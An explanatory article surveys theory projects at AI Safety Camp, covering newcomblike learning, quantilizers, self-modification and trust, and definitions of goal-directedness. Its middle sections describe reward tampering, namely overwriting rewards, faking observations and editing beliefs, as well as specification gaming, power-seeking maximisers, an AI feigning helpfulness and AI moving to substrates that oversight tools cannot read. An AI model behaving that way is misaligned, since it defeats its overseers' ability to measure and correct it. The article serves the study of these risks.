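# Agent foundations and conceptual theory projects at AI Safety Camp

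## How the camp works and which theory projects it has hosted

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit programme in which small teams spend about three months on a project meant to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. It began in 2018, and its eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. The early editions took place in person, but recent ones are online, and participants fit the work around a degree or a job. In a December 2024 funding appeal, the organisers called the camp primarily a training programme in which people learn by doing.

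The projects have little in common beyond that purpose. In AISC10, the 2025 edition, one team handed out flyers in San Francisco while another measured how much language models rely on punctuation marks. A smaller number of teams work on theory, asking what an agent is, what it means to have a goal, and when an agent deserves trust. AI Safety Camp listed three of the more than two dozen AISC10 projects under the heading "Agent Foundations", and a few others dealt with related questions.

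### Three months at ten hours a week

The camp's calendar hardly changes from year to year. According to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, people who want to lead a project apply in September and improve their proposals in October. Others apply to join the teams in November, the leads interview them in December, and the teams work from mid-January to mid-April. The 2026 homepage, AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, lists an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January, project work from 12 January to 19 April, and final presentations a few days later.

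Everyone works ten hours a week and joins a weekly team meeting. A normal team has three to five people, including the lead, so it works 420 to 700 hours over fourteen weeks, or about as much as one person working full time for two and a half to four months. That is little time for theory, where newcomers may need weeks to learn the mathematics before they can contribute.

For his AISC10 project on trust between agents, Abram Demski lectured on the research agenda nearly every week and met one-to-one with each of the four team members. The members helped revise his paper on the approach, and two became coauthors. Such a team resembles a graduate seminar attached to an existing line of research. Other teams divide up a list of experiments or split into subgroups that barely overlap.

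Two staff members, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran AISC9 in 2024 for 159 participants. Linsefors had been on one of the theory teams at the first camp. The plan for AISC11 was for Ellen to coordinate the projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, Robert Kralisch to coordinate the conceptual and technical research, and Linsefors to stay on as an adviser.

### What agent foundations is, and why some think alignment needs it

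Agent foundations is research that seeks exact, usually mathematical, accounts of agents, goals, optimisation and trust. An agent is, roughly, anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers in the field try to define these terms precisely enough to answer questions that their everyday meanings leave open. For example, people understand what it means to say that a chess program wants to win, but it is less clear whether the program would still want to win after rewriting its own code, or whether a neural network trained on a million games contains a goal at all or only a large stock of habits.

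One argument for theoretical work in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, concerns self-modification. In AI Safety Camp's published AISC10 project plans, Demski asks when an agent that can alter itself or build a successor will choose to preserve a given property, such as one that keeps it safe. Engineers can test the current system but not every version it might later write, so confidence in those versions has to come from a general result about which properties survive. Demski treats this as a case of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another, and the answer would also bear on when people can justifiably trust an AI.

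Jobst Heitzig, who led projects in AISC9 and AISC11, argues instead from how agents are designed. Most designs have the agent maximise some measure of how good the world is. In AI Safety Camp's AISC11 plans, Heitzig writes that a capable agent of this kind is dangerous unless its makers have found exactly the right measure, because hard optimisation exploits any error in it. Heitzig adds that such an agent has reason to gather power for itself, which takes power away from people. If Heitzig is right, the problem is maximisation itself, and training a maximiser more carefully would not remove it.

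Both arguments depend on how hard alignment is, and the camp's organisers have no shared position on that. The views listed on their 2026 homepage range from thinking that aligning an AI with some human is not too hard, and that the real work is to prevent misuse, to thinking that keeping a fully autonomous AI safe is impossible, so nobody should build one. Another view on the page is "We don't know WTF we're doing, so we should do some basic research." Agent foundations has most to offer people who hold that view, and least to offer those who think alignment is not too hard.

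A sceptic can also accept that the problem is hard but doubt the method. Theorems in this field describe idealised agents, and a trained neural network may not match the definitions closely enough for any theorem to apply. The theory's relevance therefore depends largely on whether systems that reliably achieve goals must have something agent-like inside them, a question Alex Altair worked on in AISC9. Results about ideal agents would be somewhat more applicable to real systems if they must, but much of the theory would not describe real systems if they need not.

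### From participants' topics to leads with a plan

The *AI Safety Camp* index on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research first appears, starts with a proposal for the camp that David Kristoffersson posted on 2 February 2018. By early June, Ellen had written about the first edition, and within days another organiser had announced the second. In these early editions, participants chose the projects and formed teams around shared interests, without team leads.

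For AISC6, in 2022, established researchers proposed projects and acted as mentors, advising teams from outside. Beth Barnes, for example, mentored Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe on a survey about how people think moral disagreements should be settled. Mentors like her are scarce and in demand at every training programme in the field.

The organisers then turned to research leads, also called project leads, who had taken over proposing projects by AISC8 in 2023. A lead proposes a project, picks the team and works on the project. In AISC9, according to AI Safety Camp, each team also had a coordinator. In its funding case for AISC10, the camp said it looks for thoughtful people who might later become well-known researchers, rather than competing with other programmes for scarce mentor time.

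Getting a project accepted takes about two months. For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp asked applicants to write a proposal on a template, which includes a question about how the project might make the world worse. Everyone who applied by 28 September got comments on their draft and at least one call with an organiser. Applicants then had until 19 October to revise, and the organisers judged the revised version. The idea doesn't have to be original, as long as the applicant understands it and credits its source.

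Either a year of a doctorate or an earlier AI Safety Camp meets the experience requirement for leading a research project. This is much less seniority than a mentor would need, but a lead must put in at least ten hours a week, which few senior researchers would give to a group of beginners. Under this system, the camp hosts theory projects only when someone with a theoretical agenda applies to lead one. In practice, the same people come back. Heitzig led a project in AISC9 and planned another for AISC11, and Benjamin Kolb, a member of his AISC9 team, led a related project in AISC10. Demski returned as a co-lead in AISC11.

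### The theory projects

The names listed for AISC1 to AISC6 are team members, because those editions had no research leads. "Aim only" marks projects whose camp summary describes the team's aim but no result; the team may have published more elsewhere. The AISC11 entries are based on plans from November 2025, before the work began.

| Edition | Lead or team | Question | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
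| AISC1, 2018 | James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse | How do learning agents fare when the outcome depends on their policy as well as their action? | Paper, NeurIPS 2021 |
| AISC2, 2018 | Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner, Jason Mancuso, Alok Singh | Can an agent detect where its reward signal is corrupt? | Workshop paper, 2019; software |
| AISC3, 2019 | Arushi Majha, Sayan Sarkar, Davide Zagami | In what ways can an agent tamper with its own reward? | Workshop paper, 2019 |
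| AISC4, 2020 | Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo, Sabrina Tang | What makes behaviour goal-directed? | Two series of posts |
| AISC6, 2022 | Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin, Callum McDougall | Why does selection produce modular systems? | Series of posts |
| AISC8, 2023 | Soft-optimisation team | How can an agent pursue a flawed goal less hard? | Team report |
| AISC9, 2024 | Lead: Alex Altair | Does reliable success at a goal imply agent structure? | Post formalising the problem |
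| AISC9, 2024 | Lead: Jobst Heitzig | Can an agent meet set targets without maximising? | Series of posts |
| AISC10, 2025 | Lead: Abram Demski | When can an agent trust another agent, or its own later self? | Paper; recorded lectures |
| AISC10, 2025 | Lead: Matthias Mayer | How can causal analysis handle variables that fix one another exactly? | Aim only |
| AISC10, 2025 | Lead: Johannes Mayer | Which algorithms build useful models of a world? | Aim only |
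| AISC10, 2025 | Lead: Will Petillo | Are language models simulators, tools or agents? | Aim only |
| AISC10, 2025 | Lead: Remmelt Ellen | How fast does the cost of controlling an AI grow? | Exploratory model |
| AISC10, 2025 | Lead: Benjamin Kolb | Which ways of limiting optimisation work in practice? | Experimental comparison |
| AISC11, 2026 | Lead: Sahil, with Abram Demski and TJ | Will AI systems go on lacking integrity? | Plan |
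| AISC11, 2026 | Lead: Matt Farr | Could AI move to forms that present safety tools cannot read? | Plan |
| AISC11, 2026 | Lead: Jobst Heitzig | Is it safer to have an agent promote human power than utility? | Plan |

AISC5, in 2021, produced mainly software and experiments. One of its teams trained agents that kept their skills in new environments but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

Johannes Mayer's project, Understand Intelligence, was the most ambitious in AISC10. Developers today obtain capable systems by letting a simple training procedure search through vast numbers of possible programs, and nobody can read the program it finds. Mayer wants to write the algorithms of intelligence by hand. He had proposed a similar project for AISC9, where he compared the goal to writing down quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. The algorithms would stay fixed and only the system's model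 of the world would change, which should make its behaviour easier to reason about. People would then give the system a narrow task of great consequence, such as uploading a human mind. In three months, the team took on the much smaller problem of how to learn patterns efficiently in simple, open-ended, computable environments. Progress on that problem would not test the project's central assumption that somebody can design by hand what has so far come only from training.

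Will Petillo's Simulator Theory team questioned whether "agent" is the right word for a language model. On the simulator view, the model continues a text, and the text may contain characters with goals even if the model has none. The team set out to compare this view with the more familiar views of the model as a tool or an agent, and to ask which kinds of training push a model from one of these towards another. The question about training matters most for safety, because it is little reassurance that a model starts out as a simulator if further training turns it into an agent.

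Ellen's project belongs to a line of work, present in the camp since AISC7, based on the view that nobody could control a fully autonomous AI well enough to keep it safe. The AISC10 plan was to build a mathematical proof from an informal model by Forrest Landry, with Anders Sandberg putting the model into notation. In its summary afterwards, the team called the work a first, exploratory step. The team asked whether the resources needed for control grow steadily, exponentially or in sudden jumps, and whether a theory of control has any sound basis, questions that come well before a proof.

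A group called Groundless brought three projects to AISC11. Autostructures was about designing interfaces and infrastructure around cheap, fast AI. The other two, AI 2037 and Matt Farr's project on substrates, were closer to theory. In AI 2037, Sahil, Demski and TJ planned to examine the claim that AI systems will continue to have trouble staying coherent in their thinking and in carrying out tasks, much as language models kept making silly errors while their scores rose. The claim is compatible with growing intelligence, efficiency and agency, so it risks being compatible with any outcome. To address this, Groundless (2025) asked participants to make specific, conditional bets and to collect evidence on both sides.

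Matt Farr's project concerns what Farr calls substrate-flexible risk. The substrate is the kind of system in which a computation runs, such as a particular neural network architecture. Researchers who study the inner workings of models build their tools for current architectures, and Farr worries that a capable AI could propose new ones on which those tools fail. Farr had already written a position paper, but according to the project plan, it gives only light evidence for its arguments. The team was to formalise the arguments and map out how experiments could test them.

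The twelfth edition will fall in early 2027 if AI Safety Camp keeps to its calendar. The organisers named no projects in their fundraiser for it, but wrote that they want to examine the research assumptions behind each proposal more rigorously during the application process. They also hope to incubate work in neglected areas, above all on slowing down AI development. They asked for money to plan further ahead, which they consider especially valuable for research agendas that the camp hosts repeatedly.

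## Agents that are part of the world they act in

Most mathematical models of an agent place it outside its environment, and the two exchange only actions, observations and rewards. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and never has to think about their own brain as part of the game. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it never appears in any environment it considers.

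An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so its actions can change how it thinks. The world may also contain copies of the agent, or people who can predict it. Comparing two options also becomes difficult. If an agent is certain that it will take a ten-dollar bill rather than a five, then taking the five has probability zero, and calculating the expected result conditional on taking it gives 0/0.

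Some theory projects at the camp left out embeddedness, including Alex Altair's AISC9 team, which did so to keep the question of agent structure manageable. Teams in other editions worked on specific problems that embeddedness causes.

### Learning in a world that predicts the learner

The AISC1 team's paper starts with an example about self-driving cars. A car that chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving will probably learn that careful driving is better, because fewer accidents make up for longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars always give way, and start cutting them off. The disadvantage of careful driving then depends on the car's policy, the rule by which it chooses, as well as on its action at a given junction.

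In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues call this kind of setting a Newcomblike decision process. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, by letting rewards and transitions between states depend directly on the policy. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the problem, an agent can take only an opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left that box empty otherwise.

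Suppose the predictor makes its guess by sampling an action from the agent's policy, and let p be the probability that this policy one-boxes. The opaque box then holds the million with probability p, whatever the agent goes on to do. One-boxing pays 1,000,000p on average and two-boxing pays 1,000,000p + 1,000. The policy as a whole earns

p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000 + 999,000p.

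This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is to always one-box, which earns $1,000,000. But for any fixed p, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. The only ratifiable policy here is to always two-box, which earns $1,000.

The team's main theorem concerns value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of how much each action is worth and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner's policy settles down, and in the long run its estimates become accurate and its choices greedy, then that policy is ratifiable. Otherwise another action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would move away from the policy. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that meets these conditions can therefore settle only on two-boxing, which earns $1,000. This is partly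 because it never stops exploring. An agent that stops trying two-boxing can stay with one-boxing for good, because it never finds out about the extra $1,000.

A learner may also never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but the learner may be unable to reach it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities you will go to and waits for you there. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest, apart from a shrinking amount of random exploration, never mixes evenly and so never converges. Learners that mix more smoothly did converge in simulations of a similar problem, as long as their randomness faded slowly enough. The team also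 constructed a three-action problem in which many of these smoother learners fail to converge, because learning moves them away from the ratifiable mixture when they are near it.

These theorems are solid but cover a limited class of learners. The team did not analyse policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and are common in language model training. They also expected most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike. Learners could in principle avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on the AISC1 results with an agent that plans for the worst case over a set of hypotheses and applies it to simple Newcomblike problems.

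### Tampering with reward

An embedded agent's reward is part of the world too, perhaps as a number in memory, and the agent may be able to change it. Getting high reward by tampering with the signal or its inputs is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. At AISC3, in Ávila, Spain, a team of three studied wireheading by starting with AIXI and moving the agent into its environment one piece at a time. Their paper, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019), describes six ways to cheat that this makes possible.

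| What changes in the model | New ways to raise reward without doing the task |
|---|---|
| Observations and rewards become part of the world | Overwrite the reward signal |
| The rule that assigns rewards becomes part of the world | Rewrite the rule so that every state earns the maximum |
| Reward depends on what the agent observes | Fake the observations, or alter the process that produces them |
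| Reward depends on what the agent believes | Edit the stored belief, or replace the procedure that updates beliefs |

The last row matters because other researchers had suggested basing reward on beliefs as a solution. A cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can gain by closing its eyes. If it loses points for believing there is dirt, closing its eyes doesn't help, because that gives it no reason to think the dirt has gone. But a robot that can edit the memory where its beliefs are stored can give itself whichever belief earns the most reward.

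The team tested four of the six routes in AIXIjs, a program that runs an approximation of AIXI in small grid worlds. The original demonstration in John Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017) included a tile that sets all future rewards to about 10^16. The team added tiles that rewrite the reward rule, fake the observations or alter the observation process. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tiles, while weaker planners sometimes missed them. This confirms that the diagrams predict what a reward maximiser will do, but not much more, because the experimenters had built the shortcut into the world and made it worth more than anything else there. The experiments don't show how often a trained system would find such a shortcut by itself.

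Majha and colleagues also conjectured that the only kind of misalignment besides wireheading is specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function as written. Their example is an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled one spot collecting points. The conjecture is hard to accept given a later camp project, at AISC5, in which agents kept their skills in new environments but pursued the wrong goal. These agents had not tampered with anything, and the reward need not have been faulty. They had learned a goal that happened to match the reward during training.

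Researchers also disagree about what counts as wireheading. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word for direct tampering with the reward signal, and treats faked inputs as a problem of limited observation, which can also affect agents that aren't part of their environment. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) counts wireheading as a form of reward hacking, but separates it from the other forms because it needs a different remedy, since a better-written reward function doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the resulting reward.

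### Optimising less hard

An agent with no access to its reward can still go wrong if its stated goal is slightly off. Suppose a hundred actions are all worth zero, and an agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks an action it estimates at plus one and gets nothing. This is called Goodhart's curse. Choosing the highest estimate also selects for error, and with more options, the agent can find larger errors.

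One response is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction. With 100 equally likely actions, a top-10% quantilizer keeps ten and raises the probability of each from 1% to 10%. No action becomes more than ten times as likely, so expected harm grows at most tenfold, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If one of the hundred does 1,000 units of damage, expected harm is 10 units under the base distribution and at most 100 with the quantilizer. With a maximiser, it is 1,000 if the harmful action has the highest estimated value.

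The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is, and it weakens as the agent makes more choices. A disaster that requires three particular choices in a row could become a thousand times as likely. The quantilizer also gives up performance when the estimates are right.

Jeremy Gillen, who led the AISC8 team, had already proposed a refinement in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, in which the agent should know how reliable its goal is and limit its optimisation accordingly. The team planned to develop variations on the quantilizer based on this idea, but in their *AISC team report* of June 2023 they reported spending most of their time on the foundations of agency.

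The team had come across an argument that seems to make soft optimisation unnecessary. If an agent has correct beliefs about how its estimates go wrong, it can correct for the errors and then maximise without restraint. In one of the team's simulations, the error in each estimate was normally distributed, but its spread varied at random from action to action. Expected true value was greatest at moderate estimates and fell back towards the average at very high ones, because an extreme estimate is more likely to reflect a large error than a large value. An agent that knows this can maximise expected value by choosing actions with moderate estimates.

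So soft optimisation makes sense only if the agent's beliefs about its own goal are wrong in some way. The team argued that they would be wrong because nobody can write down the right starting beliefs. These would have to include everything the designers know about where the estimates fail, including rules such as not killing people, and the agent may have no reliable way to correct them after deployment. An agent that maximises using flawed beliefs about its errors is still maximising a flawed estimate, so Goodhart's curse applies again. The team admitted that they were still confused about what correct starting beliefs would look like.

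This is a reasonable case for caution, but it doesn't establish that quantilizing is the right kind, and the team had not finished their experiments on that. They also showed that stochastic gradient descent, a basic method for training neural networks, is itself a soft optimiser if its step size stays constant, because it hovers around the best solution without settling there. This offers little reassurance, because a training process that fits a network loosely can still produce a network that pursues its goal hard.

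### Targets, human power and a first comparison

Jobst Heitzig's AISC9 project tried to avoid maximisation. An aspiration-based agent gets a target for the expected outcome. If the target is 70 units, and one plan would yield 50 on average and another 90, the agent can choose between them with equal probability. Usually many plans meet the target, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as how little they disturb everything else. Much of the safety depends on those criteria, because some ways of producing exactly 70 units are harmful.

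For AISC11, Heitzig planned to study agents with a different objective, human power, which is roughly how wide a range of goals people can achieve. Such an agent would not need to know what people want, and would have a reason not to take power from them. But any formula for human power is an imperfect measure, so an agent that maximised it hard would face Goodhart's curse again.

Benjamin Kolb, who had been on Gillen's team, led an AISC10 project that compared soft optimisation methods in practice. The baseline was KL-regularised reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models. It penalises the agent according to how far its behaviour moves, on average, from a reference policy. Unlike a quantilizer, it sets no limit on how much more likely a single action can become. Suppose 99 of the 100 equally likely actions score 0 and one scores 10 by mistake. With a penalty weight of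 1, the regularised agent takes that action more than 99% of the time, while the top-10% quantilizer takes it 10% of the time.

The team struggled to find tasks with a suitable reference policy, and settled on one multi-step reinforcement learning task and one language-model task. According to AI Safety Camp, their versions of quantilization did better than the baseline in both. This is encouraging for an idea that researchers had discussed for years but rarely tried. The results are not enough to recommend quantilization in general, because the team tested only one task of each kind and the camp's summary includes no effect sizes.

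### Trusting a modified self

In *Seeking Collaborators*, the description of his AISC10 project, Abram Demski defines the tiling problem as the question of which properties survive self-modification. A property tiles if an agent that has it, and expects its successor to have it, will not choose to remove it.

Researchers first studied tiling in agents that act only on what they can prove, and ran into Löb's theorem. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, because it could then prove false statements too. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that such an agent cannot prove its own current reasoning sound, let alone that of an equally powerful successor.

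*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers agents that maximise expected utility. These agents only need to expect that the successor will do at least as well as they would, rather than prove that every future action will be safe.

Newcomb's problem shows why some decision theories fail to tile. An agent that waits until the boxes are in front of it and then picks the better action will take both. Before the prediction, the same agent would rather replace its decision procedure with one that takes only one box, because that raises its expected winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000. Updateless decision theory avoids this by judging every possible response by the agent's initial beliefs, before it has observed anything, and by those beliefs one-boxing is already the better choice. An updateless agent expects no gain from rewriting itself to respond differently to some observation,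 because if the new response were better by its initial beliefs, it would already have planned to respond that way.

So the agent approves of a successor that makes decisions as it does, from the same beliefs and values. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* restates the formal result that an agent of this kind has no strict preference for modifying itself if its initial beliefs are coherent and it is logically omniscient. Omniscience is a severe condition because it requires the agent to know everything that follows from its beliefs, including whatever its successor will compute, whereas trust matters most when the successor is too clever to predict. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace omniscience with a condition on how the agent learns.

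In his *Understanding trust project update* of January 2026, Demski named another weakness of the paper, which he had drafted before the camp began. The paper treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain. A follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, lets any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking. This is closer to how a real embedded agent works, since it could damage itself by accident.

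The result also leaves room for change, since an agent that doesn't strictly prefer a rewrite may still be indifferent to it. Tiling protects bad goals as well as good ones, so an agent with the wrong values would have no reason to fix them. Demski acknowledged in the project plan that researchers might completely solve tiling between AI systems without learning much about when people can trust an AI. He hopes to extend the theory to agents that are uncertain about human values, and to people who are uncertain about their own values.

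A commenter on the plan suggested that it would be easier to assume the learning algorithm stays fixed and study only what it produces. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm, nobody can rule out that it contains smaller agents with their own views about self-improvement. This reply is fair for today's neural networks, but it also shows how different they are from the agents in the theorem.

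Soft optimisation makes the problem harder. A quantilizer's top 10% of actions may well include building a successor that maximises, and the limit on optimisation would end once it picked that action. Demski's plan calls soft optimisation a critical safety tool. It suggests the worst-case methods of infra-Bayesianism, the approach behind the 2026 work on Newcomblike problems, as a possible way to make soft optimisation tile.

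## What a goal is and whether it shows in an agent's internal structure

The results on reward tampering, soft optimisation and trust all start from an agent whose goal is written down. A trained neural network has no written goal, so researchers can only study its behaviour or its internal structure. Several camp teams have tried to work out what they could learn about its goals from either one.

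### Trying to win and being able to win

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that any system can be described as maximising a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The common view that a system has a goal if it maximises a utility function therefore rules nothing out. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives the value 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history.

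The philosopher Daniel Dennett would say a system has a goal only when assuming one predicts its behaviour better, or with less work, than describing its mechanism. In *Focus*, Adam Shimi (2020), who was on the AISC4 team, accepted this but objected to a prediction people often draw from it, that the system will reach its goal. The Go program AlphaGo consistently loses to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it is still trying to win. Shimi wanted to measure trying separately from succeeding.

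Shimi represents a goal as a set of states, with a reward of 1 for being in one of them and 0 otherwise. Shimi then considers every policy that reinforcement learning could produce with that reward, including poor ones from early in training. A system has high focus on the goal if its policy is close to one of these, where distance is roughly the share of situations in which the two act differently. For example, a chess beginner who grabs undefended pieces and soon gets checkmated plays much like a half-trained program, so the beginner has high focus on winning, even though a measure based on results would give them a score of almost zero.

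Training can start from any policy, including one that moves at random, and with no training that policy stays the same. So without a minimum amount of training, every player has perfect focus on winning. To fix this, Shimi suggested requiring training to update every state at least once. A commenter objected that a program that had visited every position in Go would already be extremely strong, so the condition would again exclude weak players. Shimi dropped the condition and had no replacement for it.

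Focus also doesn't identify a single goal. Suppose an agent in a row of 1,000 rooms can either move on to the next room or return to the first. An agent that wants to reach room 500 and one that wants to reach room 501 act differently only in room 500, so each is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal. An agent is also at least as focused on a broad goal as on any narrower goal inside it, so one that fetches bananas is at least as focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". Shimi proposed discounting goals that are too easy to satisfy, but didn't settle by how much.

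These were early ideas. Shimi, Collman and colleagues, in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, described the posts in their first series as the views of individual authors more than a consensus. In January 2021 three of the four members, Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, published a literature review that extracted five tests for any definition:

- Goals must be a narrower class than all utility functions, or something else altogether.
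- Explaining a system by its goal should predict more than a mechanical explanation, and increasingly so as goal-directedness rises.
- A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its surroundings change.
- It should take account of consequences further in the future.
- It needs only a minimal ability to reach the goal, but should pursue it more efficiently the more goal-directed it is.

The chess beginner passes the last test, because on Dennett's view a weak player has poor beliefs about chess and moves sensibly given those beliefs. Quantilizers fit the test less well, because they are supposed to achieve a goal while deliberately pursuing it less efficiently.

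One of the two proposals the team found most promising was Vanessa Kosoy's, which uses description length. A policy has goal-directed intelligence g if, for some utility function and some initial beliefs, every policy that does at least as well takes at least g more bits to describe than the function and beliefs do. A utility function that singles out the twitching robot's exact twitches takes about as many bits to describe as the twitches themselves, so it gives the robot little or no goal-directed intelligence. The other proposal was to call a system goal-directed if utility maximisation is the most efficient description of it, though nobody had said exactly how to measure efficiency.

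Some readers objected to collecting intuitions at all. They preferred to look for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk work, and to reject those arguments if none exists. The team replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition works. They were betting that the arguments would hold up about as well under a definition close to common usage as under any other.

### Behaviour or mechanism

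Dennett's test counts a thermostat as having a goal. Definitions based on mechanism usually don't, because they require the system to search through possible plans and choose one by its expected results, which a thermostat doesn't do. There is a safety argument for defining goals by mechanism. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an AI with bad goals may act helpfully because helpfulness is useful to it, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable.

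*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalises Dennett's behavioural approach by measuring how well one can predict a system's actions from the assumption that it is optimising some utility function. For the goal of reaching the cheese in a maze, a mouse that wanders at random scores lowest and a mouse that always takes the single best turn scores highest. But a clumsy mouse that badly wants the cheese would score low.

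Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, come closer to what Shimi wanted. They compare a model's score on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes with a noisy instrument. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and they would average 17 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible improvement over random. A model with weak skills still scores 1 if it uses them fully. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements than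 when measuring was the whole task. Those models are now old, so the method matters more than the scores. The method requires a task that can be split into parts that test each ability separately, which is easier with blocks than with chess.

Everitt and colleagues list the AISC4 team's review among the works that equate goal-directedness with task performance. This is unfair because the team began by separating the two, although the review's efficiency test partly reintroduces performance.

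Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can succeed. One of their objections is that the same behaviour can fit goals that differ in detail. A player who wants to win a tennis match and one who wants to win it by a certain margin may hit the same shots, and a mouse's goal could be a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. Examining a network's internal states doesn't remove the problem, since a classifier trained on them still needs examples that somebody has labelled as goal-directed. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness only shows how well a chosen model fits a system, and is not objective.

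That is a good argument against a detector that finds unknown goals without guidance, which is the tool safety researchers would most like to have. It applies less to narrower questions. Someone who wants to know whether an AI is trying to block access to its own weights has already chosen the goal to look for, and can compare several systems using the same model.

### Why selection might produce modules

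If systems that achieve goals tend to have certain internal parts, researchers at least know what to look for. John Wentworth uses the term "selection theorem" for a result showing that selecting systems for some behaviour tends to produce a certain internal structure. At AISC6, Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall looked for a selection theorem about modularity. A system is modular if its parts interact a lot internally and little with one another.

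Biology has two explanations for modules. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simple circuits and neural networks in a computer, switching the task every few generations between versions that shared the same subproblems. Suppose a network has to report whether there is an object on the left and an object on the right, and later whether there is an object on either side. A network with a separate part for each side only has to change how it combines their answers, while a tangled network has to change much more, so selection favours the modular one. The other explanation is that connections use resources, so a system tends to lose those it doesn't need, including any between parts that solve independent subproblems.

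To test either explanation on neural networks, researchers need a measure of modularity. The usual measures count connections or add up their weights, but a heavily weighted connection carries no information if the signal on it never changes. The AISC6 team instead proposed measuring how much information the parts exchange. They did not prove a selection theorem, but they supplied hypotheses and a candidate measure for one, and published ten experiments that they invited readers to run.

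### Does behaving like an agent require being one inside?

Alex Altair's AISC9 team used the term "agent structure" for the combination of three modules, a world model, a planning process and a representation of values. The world model starts out ignorant and learns from observations. The planner proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and the values determine which result the system prefers.

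In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) revived the question for systems that steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states. Altair and six teammates spent early 2024 trying to formalise it.

The researchers began with two systems that take turns, an environment and a policy. The environment sends an observation, the policy updates its memory and sends back an action, and the environment changes in response. The policy receives only the observations, while the researchers judge its performance by the environment's full state. A policy is anything that can take part in this exchange, whether or not it has agent structure.

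The class of environments also has to be varied. A robot that keeps its left hand on the wall will always find the exit of a maze without loops, and it needs no map, plan or goal. If every environment were such a maze, perfect performance would not be evidence of agent structure. In a maze with loops, the same robot can circle one block of wall forever. The hope is that with enough variety, no such trick works in every environment.

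The team needed to describe policies in a way that captures their structure as well as their behaviour, for instance as programs. Tyler Tracy, a member of the team, gave the example of two sorting programs that return the same output for every list but have different structures. One repeatedly splits the list, and the other inserts items one at a time.

The team then imagined running every policy in every environment for t steps and keeping only the policies whose performance is within a distance δ of the ideal. Performance could be expected utility, averaged over the environments. Using a utility function to measure performance doesn't assume what the team wanted to prove, because a policy can score well on a utility function without containing one.

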